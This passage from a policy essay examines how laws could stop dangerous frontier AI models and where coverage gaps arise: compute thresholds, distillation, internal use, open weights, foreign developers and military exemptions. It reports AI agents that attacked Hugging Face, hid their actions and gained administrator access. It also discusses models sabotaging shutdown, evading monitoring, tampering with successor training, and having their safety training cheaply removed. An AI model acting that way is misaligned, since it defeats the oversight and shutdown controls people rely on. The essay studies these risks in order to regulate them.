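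The public still depends heavily on the developer for information about the July attack. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate only activity between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get answers, because a judge can order a defendant to hand over documents.

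### Powers to stop a model

A fine does not stop a model that is attacking someone now. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to get two Anthropic models withdrawn, but Congress has not passed a law for stopping a dangerous model. Three proposals would create such a law.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Secretary of Homeland Security |
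| Main ground | Imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A dangerous loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release, so they could have stopped OpenAI's test. Provisional orders would last up to 45 days and final orders up to 90. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. The attack on Hugging Face took less time than that, and the Secretary would have had to learn of it from the victim.

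Fines alone might not secure compliance. If a suspended model earned a quarter of OpenAI's revenue, or about $27 million a day, the company would earn more by ignoring the order than it would lose to a $10 million daily penalty. The bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which is likely to matter more to the executives who decide whether to obey.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would let the government block a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal court. It would bar every other agency and official from suspending one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws.

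There is a serious argument for involving a court. In June, when some critics suspected retaliation, a judge could have asked for evidence before customers lost access to Anthropic's models. In an emergency, a federal judge can also issue a temporary restraining order within hours. Proof is a greater difficulty than speed, because under Anthropic's draft the model would keep running until the government had made its case. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop the model first and justify the decision afterwards. Anthropic's draft therefore protects developers better against a mistaken or vindictive official, but it protects the public less well than the FRONTIER Act when the evidence is incomplete.

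Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It would require developers to be able to restrict, slow or shut down their models, and to obey federal orders to do so. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials could act if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring or pursued a goal its developer never intended. These triggers are themselves misaligned behaviour, so the government would not have to wait for an injury or estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The response would have to be proportionate, and might begin with reducing the model's computing power.

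The agents that attacked Hugging Face hid some of their actions, so they would probably have set off one of these triggers. But the bill applies only to companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it might not have covered the unreleased model.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. He also warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies might treat the legal minimum as sufficient instead of competing on safety. His objection about speed is strong against orders from Washington, since nobody in government knew about the July attack until Hugging Face reported it. It is weaker against the duty to build a shutdown mechanism, because a developer could use the mechanism without waiting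 for an order.

A shutdown switch would work only while the developer controlled the computers running the model, because a stolen or copied model could keep running elsewhere. The model would also have to be unable to disable the switch, which is a concern because California alleges that OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to critical systems inside the company. A regulator could test this by giving security specialists the same access as an agent and having them try to disable the switch.

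## Which developers and systems escape the rules?

A power to stop dangerous models is useful only against the models and companies the law covers. Governments often exempt their own systems, and private developers can escape if they are too small, do not release their models, or work abroad. A company may also be able to rewrite the duty it must meet.

### Small developers and efficient models

Most frontier laws use computing power to decide which models count, and money to decide which developers owe the heavier duties.

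| Law or bill | Computing power used in training | Money test for heavier duties | Who can change the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million a year | The legislature |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10^26 operations | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |
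| FRONTIER Act, top tier | Over 10^26 operations | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations | None | The European Commission, up or down |

Thresholds are usually meant to spare small companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that outside bodies judge safety arguments across the industry, but that they avoid burdening smaller developers unnecessarily.

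A developer that trains efficiently can build a strong model below the compute threshold. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. DeepSeek had built R1 on a model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, or 3% of the American threshold.

Training also keeps getting more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, and would drop below the European threshold a few months later. The largest companies keep using more computing power, so the thresholds should continue to cover their best models. But they would miss later models that needed less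 computing power to reach the same abilities that worried lawmakers.

Spending tests weaken in a similar way. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated in September 2026 that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The estimate doesn't cover training costs, but if development costs fell as fast, an ability that takes $1 billion to develop today would take about $6 million in two years, far below the FRONTIER Act's spending test. Low running costs also matter because a small model often gives better answers when it works on a problem for longer, and a training threshold doesn't count that extra computing power.

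The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act lets an official raise the thresholds but not lower them. Allowing increases makes sense because cheaper hardware will let more ordinary companies train harmless models above 10^26 operations. But the official must also cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let a developer build a dangerous model with less computing power. The official could reach that conclusion in one of the reviews the bill requires every two years, but only Congress could act on it. The European Commission has more freedom. It can designate an individual model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk, and can also accept a provider's argument that a model above it poses none.

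Revenue tests exempt developers that have ample funding but no sales. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars while planning to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. A laboratory with no revenue could train the most capable model in the world and have only the lightest duties under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap because it covers only developers that meet both its revenue test and its spending test. Anthropic's legislative proposal would close the gap by covering developers that meet either test.

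The bill combines the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot escape the rules by splitting into smaller companies. But it defines affiliates as companies linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes subsidiaries the developer owns directly. SB 53 covers both direct and indirect control, so the omission is probably a drafting mistake that a court could disregard.

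Distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers, is another way to stay below the computing threshold. The American definitions count the computing power used to train and fine-tune the small model, but not the power used to train the large one. The EU also counts the power used to generate training data, but this makes little difference. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce a token, which is a word or part of a word. Producing a trillion tokens would therefore take about 2 × 10^23 operations, a fiftieth of the European threshold. The small model could learn much of the large model's information about viruses, for instance, without its safeguards, some of which are filters that run outside the model.

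New York's first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. The FRONTIER Act covers them only in an emergency. An order suspending a frontier model would also apply to models trained largely on its outputs, if they were developed after the order took effect. The order would bind only the original developer and anyone knowingly working with it, so an unrelated company that had copied the model's abilities would not have to stop.

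### Research and internal use

Lawmakers have tried not to obstruct research. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Under the FRONTIER Act, sharing a model with outsiders does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so the developer does not have to publish a transparency report first. This makes it easier for outside testers to examine a model while the developer can still fix it. But a company could give an early version to thousands of customers, collect their comments and call this an evaluation.

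The exemption for internal use is harder to justify for frontier developers. A recital of the EU AI Act treats a model as being on the market if its developer builds it into a product, but exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption makes sense for a bank that trains a model to sort its own files. It is less clear whether it should apply when an AI company uses its best model to write the code for the next one. A regulator could argue that this work is essential to the company's future products, while the company could reply that no customer uses the model.

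Misalignment may be more dangerous inside an AI company than outside it. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges that the kinds of misalignment it considers most plausible are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use than through use inside the company. One reason, given in its scaling policy, is that a model working inside an AI company may have the chance to manipulate how its successors are trained and to tamper with the evidence about their safety.

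SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with the act and the EU Code, appears narrower. It covers released models, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases" and only for risks from circumventing oversight. If an employee used an unreleased model without its usual filters to help design a biological weapon, the danger would fall outside that description, because the model would have obeyed its user and evaded no oversight.

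Duties that begin at release can also be delayed when a developer holds a model back out of caution. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures can keep up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Holding back a model protects the public from misuse, but it also postpones the public transparency report that SB 53 requires on release, while the developer can still use the model itself. Amodei has called for risk assessments that cover internal models, which would remove this side effect.

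### Published weights

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The EU exempts free and open models from some documentation duties, partly because publishing a model helps researchers and small companies and already reveals much about it. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the publisher of a model above the threshold must normally still assess and mitigate its risks. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no special exemption for open weights. Under the federal bill, releasing the weights of an existing model could require a new transparency report.

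After publishing a model, a developer can no longer monitor its users or withdraw it. In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power of the original training, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

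The American definitions add the computing power used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training, so a hobbyist who strips the safeguards from a downloaded frontier model still has a frontier model. It is unclear whether the hobbyist has "trained" the model, which would make them a frontier developer. Even then, they would owe only the lightest duties, and officials would have to identify them to enforce those duties.

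Open models are close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average gap at three months, or about seven points on its index of capabilities. But in September 2026 it reported that the best score on that index had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate a seven-point gap is about six months. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

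Models behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 report in which Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Defenders can also download such models and use them to find flaws. But a law that makes developers of closed models guard a dangerous ability may delay its spread by only a few months.

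In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of the largest closed models. It exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there was little point in restricting a model when anyone could download a better one. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. If the rule had survived, it would have covered fewer models whenever someone published a stronger open one.

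### Frameworks that companies can rewrite

Some companies' safety policies also depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put those measures in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The company dropped this promise in February 2026. One executive argued that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing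 ahead", Semafor reported.

The two policies now treat a reckless competitor differently:

| If a rival releases a riskier system | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 wording | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the company | It may lower the safeguards it requires | It may go ahead without meeting the standards it recommends for the whole industry |
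| What it must do first | Confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise | If its case rests largely on rivals' risks, get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and analyse the competition in a risk report |
| Minimum safeguards | More protective than the rival's | Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but no guarantee for the most advanced models |

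OpenAI's minimum could be very low, because almost any safeguard is more protective than none. Its condition on overall risk is stricter, but the company decides for itself whether it has met it. Anthropic has promised to delay a model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe. It has also promised a delay if all competitors with similar models can make such a case and Anthropic has not matched them. Neither promise applies when one competitor is reckless and close behind, which is when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest.

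Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument against relying on voluntary promises. It also supports a mandate, because a law that binds every competitor removes the main reason for making safeguards conditional.

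SB 53 has not turned Anthropic's and OpenAI's own safety policies into law. Both companies publish separate documents to comply with the act. Anthropic's is called the Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI's legal document has no clause about rivals, so a competitor's recklessness does not excuse OpenAI from following it. But California may find it harder to enforce promises that OpenAI makes only in the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project based its February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on that framework. A similar complaint today would probably have to cite the legal document, which describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control as "exploratory".

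Companies can also amend the frameworks that the law requires. Letting them do so makes sense because tests go out of date and a fixed framework could force a developer to keep using a poor method. But SB 53 gives a company 30 days after making a change to publish it. If a model failed to meet its framework on Monday, the company could weaken the framework on Tuesday, release the model on Wednesday and explain the change weeks later. The FRONTIER Act also allows 30 days for the explanation, but a company could not go below the minimum requirements that federal officials would set. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter, since the board must approve any change and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

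Developers can revise their own rules after failing to meet them, as Anthropic did. In 2024 the company finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, according to Anthropic (2026). It then extended the interval to six months because rushing had made the tests worse. In May 2025 it decided that its next security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the main danger came from users getting round safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

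Anthropic disclosed both changes, and both may have been sensible. But a regulator would have struggled to tell whether they were sensible or just convenient, because Anthropic set the requirement, judged its own performance and chose the remedy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the 2026 version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and concludes that it depends on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time.

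### Developers abroad

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Non-EU providers must appoint a representative in the EU, unless the model is open and poses no systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act covers developers operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which is broad enough to include a Chinese company with American customers. But it does not require foreign developers to appoint anyone in the United States. An emergency order takes effect only when officials serve it on the developer, which can take months if the company is in China.

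A foreign developer with American offices, customers or bank accounts has reason to comply with American rules because it could lose them. A developer that only publishes model weights may have none of these, and courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties.

Italy's experience with DeepSeek shows the difference between blocking a service and blocking a model. DeepSeek told the country's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In January 2025 the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the DeepSeek app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

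The US government could try a wider ban. In 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, using rules on technology from foreign adversaries. But those rules rest on an emergency-powers law that protects the exchange of informational materials. A federal judge relied on that protection in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok, and the operator of a website that hosts published weights could make the same argument.

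The companies that distribute foreign models are easier to reach than the developers. Within two weeks of R1's release, Microsoft and Amazon were offering it on their cloud services. The main duties in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply to whoever trained a model, so an American company that only hosts a foreign one has none of them. An emergency order under the federal bill could bind a host that knew of the order and was working with the developer, but probably not someone with no ties to the developer who had saved a copy. Hadfield's proposed register would go further by penalizing businesses that use unregistered models. That would keep those models out of most legitimate commerce, but it wouldn't stop someone from running one on their own computer to carry out an attack.

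## Would governments hold their own AI to the same rule?

Governments also buy and run frontier models, some for intelligence work and war. They have exempted much of this use from the rules they write for companies.

### What the exemptions cover

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems to the extent that they serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armed forces. Recital 24 justifies it on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better framework for military AI.

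The word "exclusively" narrows the military exclusion. Under the recital, a company that sells one system to both an army and a hospital must make it comply with the Act, although the army's own use remains exempt. The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, whereas the scientific research exclusion mentions both systems and models. Article 55's duty to mitigate systemic risk applies to models, so a provider probably can't avoid this duty by adding a military customer. A model built only for an army would probably be exempt from it, because the Act also leaves member states' national security powers untouched.

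Some critics think the exclusion is still too wide. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University warns that civilian and military AI are becoming harder to distinguish, and notes that some European companies develop military AI and also supply the police. A 2024 post on Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier rulings of the EU's highest court, and that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. A future ruling could therefore narrow the exclusion.

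The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) requires countries that join to apply it to AI activities by public authorities and their contractors, but gives them more freedom in how they deal with other private companies. It excludes national defence. Countries also need not apply it to activities "related to" their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The EU Act's exemption is narrower because it covers only systems used "exclusively" for such purposes. Under the Convention, a state could try to exempt a police system because its intelligence service also used it, which would not work under the EU Act.

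The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act instead excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 has the same exclusion. A large developer's safety framework must still apply to all its frontier models, including those it sells to the military, but it does not have to address the risks of lawful military use.

Suppose the air force uses a model to plan strikes. If commanders lawfully order a strike that kills 60 enemy soldiers, it makes sense not to treat those deaths as an AI safety failure. The case is harder if the model picks a target nobody ordered it to attack, and the bill does not settle it. The developer could argue that the operation as a whole was lawful government activity, and a regulator could reply that nobody had authorised what the model did.

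The exclusion could also distort the verifier's assessment of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, the definition lets the verifier count the model's benefits to the military but not the risks of lawful military use.

| | Model with civil and military customers | System built only for the military |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider must comply, but military use is exempt | Exempt |
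| Council of Europe convention | Covers public bodies' civil uses; states may leave out national security uses | Exempt |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer must comply, but risks from lawful federal activity don't count | Probably covers a contractor's model, with the same gap; may not cover a model the government trains itself |

The FRONTIER Act's duty to report any loss of control applies no matter who is using the model, so it has no such gap. But a developer can report only what it knows, and it may know very little about what happens on a classified network.

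### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A developer can also restrict military use through its contracts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had a version called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

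The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national security, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The government was threatening to force a developer to remove limits on its AI, the opposite of what an alignment mandate would do.

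Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had punished it without a prior hearing. The law in her case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. Days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei to say they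 were "very close" to a deal.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority relied on a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

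Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that contractors would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In her view, Congress meant the law to protect against threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

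The courts also differed over what Anthropic could do to a model the Pentagon was using. Judge Lin found that the military restrictions existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a deployed model. The D.C. Circuit majority thought that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions when it trained the next model, and that a defence system might then "fail to engage" when needed. It noted that Claude had already refused some requests from government users. Judge Lin had examined one of these refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

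On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the full court would probably take the case (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, Judge Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider bans, but defence contractors still can't use Claude in their Pentagon work (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

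If, under the appeals court's reading, training a model to refuse some requests counts as manipulating it, the Pentagon can treat an alignment technique as a security risk whenever the refusals get in its way. A mandate could protect developers by requiring particular refusals, but only if it applied to military models. The Pentagon could not then replace a careful supplier with a more compliant one.

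### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's main argument is that the president is elected and Anthropic is not. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company for an exception to its restrictions. A commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's approval. A company could also change its restrictions for commercial reasons, or because its executives disliked a particular war.

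Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. He defended the restriction on weapons by saying that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets alone. He also defended the restriction on surveillance, saying that existing law had not anticipated AI. Officials can lawfully buy or collect many scattered records about people. Until recently they had too few staff to combine these records into a profile of every citizen, but a model could do it.

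Congress could settle the surveillance question and has a better claim to do so than Anthropic or the Pentagon. The weapons question is partly technical. An elected president can decide whether to use autonomous weapons, but that decision doesn't improve a model's ability to tell soldiers from civilians. Independent testers could examine Anthropic's claim that Claude wasn't ready for this use, and the Pentagon would have as much reason as anyone to want the results.

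The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions would have had little effect on its plans, and the dispute was mainly about who had the authority to impose them. The government also does not object to safeguards in general, since it suspended two Anthropic models in June in a dispute over a way to bypass their safeguards.

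### Should military AI be exempt?

Governments have good reasons to treat military AI differently. An enemy could learn from a published safety framework what a system can do and how to defeat it. Rival armed forces may not follow the same rules, so a country that delays a new system for months of tests could be at a disadvantage in a war. And elected governments already answer to voters, legislatures and courts for how they use force.

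Secrecy justifies keeping the test results from the public, but not skipping the tests. SB 53 already lets companies redact details that would endanger national security. The argument about rivals is stronger against restrictions on what the military may do than against a duty to make its systems reliable, since a general gains nothing from a drone that ignores an order to return. But testing takes time, and in wartime a government might reasonably accept a less reliable system to get it sooner.

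Democratic control is weakest where the exemption applies most fully, because voters can't judge a classified system they have never heard of. The dangers may also be greatest there, since a misaligned model connected to weapons or military networks could do more damage than one that answers customers' questions, and it may have fewer safeguards. For example, the commercial version of Claude has monitoring software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov's can only record risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

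Military AI is still tested despite the exemption. Judge Lin's order describes how the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for use. In 2023 the Pentagon also issued a directive requiring autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the Pentagon wrote that directive, can amend it, and lets its own deputy secretary waive the required reviews when there is an urgent military need. This resembles SB 53's arrangement for companies, except that no attorney general can sue the Pentagon for breaking its directive.

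### Obedient AI and the human check

An AI system that reliably obeyed the government could itself be dangerous. Governments act through soldiers and officials, who can refuse an illegal order. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, who had run the EPA during the dispute over car emissions, also refused and left office. The next official in line carried out the order, but the departures caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor.

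LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that AI could remove this check. Officials have their own values, a duty to obey the law, and reason to fear prosecution if they break it. A government could build AI systems that had none of these and did as they were told. A single AI system might also eventually do the work of a whole department, so it could do more harm than one disobedient or corrupt official.

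If a mandate defines alignment as following the user's intent, a model that helped an official persecute opponents would fully comply. Requiring government AI to obey the law would rule out some abuses but, as LawAI concedes, not those that exploit gaps in the law. A model could also refuse on ethical grounds, as an official might, but someone has to choose its ethics. If a company does, the Pentagon's objection to unelected executives applies again.

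LawAI would give that choice to Congress. Its proposal is modelled on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials, but approval would take an ordinary act passed by both houses. Congress would first ban AI from certain sensitive government work, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military operations. To use an AI system for such work, the president would have to send Congress a detailed description of the system, its safeguards and its test results. Congress could approve the system, demand changes or refuse. Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and companies that deliberately helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

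A system's general character is hard to specify in a statute, but the proposal would let elected representatives examine it, much as senators question a nominee. A new congressional office with its own technical experts would advise them. But a Congress controlled by the president's party might approve whatever it was sent, while a divided one might approve nothing and leave useful systems idle. The proposal also allows testing and development without approval, so an agency could use a system for years by calling it a trial. And it would address only one part of the dispute with Anthropic, because the suggested list covers domestic surveillance but not autonomous weapons used abroad.

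### Inspectors with security clearances

A government could keep its systems secret and still let outsiders check them, if the outsiders had security clearances. LawAI's proposed congressional office would have cleared staff and secure computers for assessing classified systems. The US government already clears private companies for secret work; Anthropic, for example, received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

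American nuclear weapons plants offer a precedent. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency whose cleared staff inspect the Energy Department's plants. The board publishes recommendations, omitting classified details, and the Energy Secretary must publicly accept or reject them. It can't order the department to do anything, and Congress excluded the safety of the weapons themselves from its remit. A similar board for AI would need to examine the models connected to weapons, because those are the ones exempted from the mandates.

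Inspectors would also need direct access to the systems. The court that approves secret surveillance in the United States depends largely on what the government tells it. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The judges had approved all four applications. An AI inspector who read only an agency's own test reports could be misled in the same way.

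The executive branch normally decides who gets a clearance, so an agency could delay or exclude an inspector it disliked. Congress could reduce this risk by setting deadlines for clearances and letting inspectors report directly to its committees. It would also have to decide what happens when a system fails inspection. A fine would only move public money from one account to another, but Congress could refuse to fund the system until the agency fixed it.

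## When does one exception defeat the whole rule?

An exemption for an army, a foreign company or a small developer leaves part of the risk in place. How much that matters depends largely on whether careful developers can make up for a careless one.

### Total effort and weakest links

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished several ways a group's safety can depend on its members. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with a city wall. In the total-effort case, the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, so one builder can make up for another who does nothing. In the weakest-link case, attackers will climb over the lowest point, so the city is only as safe as the laziest builder's stretch, and extra height elsewhere is wasted. In the best-shot case, only the greatest single effort counts, as when a city has several walls and the highest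 one keeps attackers out.

Protection from misaligned AI combines these cases. AI Impacts (2016) suggested that different components of developing safe AI might each belong to a different category. Research is close to best-shot, because if one laboratory publishes a reliable way to align models, every other laboratory can use it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that companies may underinvest in safety because each pays for its own work but shares the benefit with everyone. Using the research is closer to weakest-link, because a published method does not protect anyone from a developer that ignores it.

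Varian's model assumes that each party weighs the cost of taking care against its own benefit from a working system. In the weakest-link case, the party with the lowest benefit relative to its cost sets the level of safety for everyone, because no one gains by taking more care than that party does. Adding parties makes such a system less reliable, since a larger group is more likely to include a party with a very high cost of care.

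Under strict liability, one party must compensate another for every failure, so the other has no reason to take care. Varian shows that this rule fails in the weakest-link case and that courts need a standard of due care for each party. This supports giving every developer the same minimum duty.

People may behave better than the theory predicts. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the least free riding in weakest-link games, where anyone who contributes less immediately lowers the result for everyone, including themselves. But *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that an AI developer that slows down for safety also puts itself at a competitive disadvantage.

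### The arithmetic of one exemption

The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so that one developer's failure makes another's no more or less likely. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 40%:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

A mandate that cut each developer's chance to 0.5% would reduce the total to about 5%:

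1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 0.05

Now exempt one developer, whose chance stays at 5%:

1 − (0.995^9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.09

The exemption nearly doubles the remaining risk, from 5% to 9%, but the mandate still achieves almost nine-tenths of the risk reduction it would without the exemption.

A method from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) helps to explain this result. It treats catastrophe as a hazard, meaning the chance that it happens in a given month if it has not happened already. Hazards add up, and a total hazard of *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 0.01 a month totals 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. In the ten-developer example, each 5% chance corresponds to a hazard of 0.051, so the total is 0.51 and the probability is 40%.

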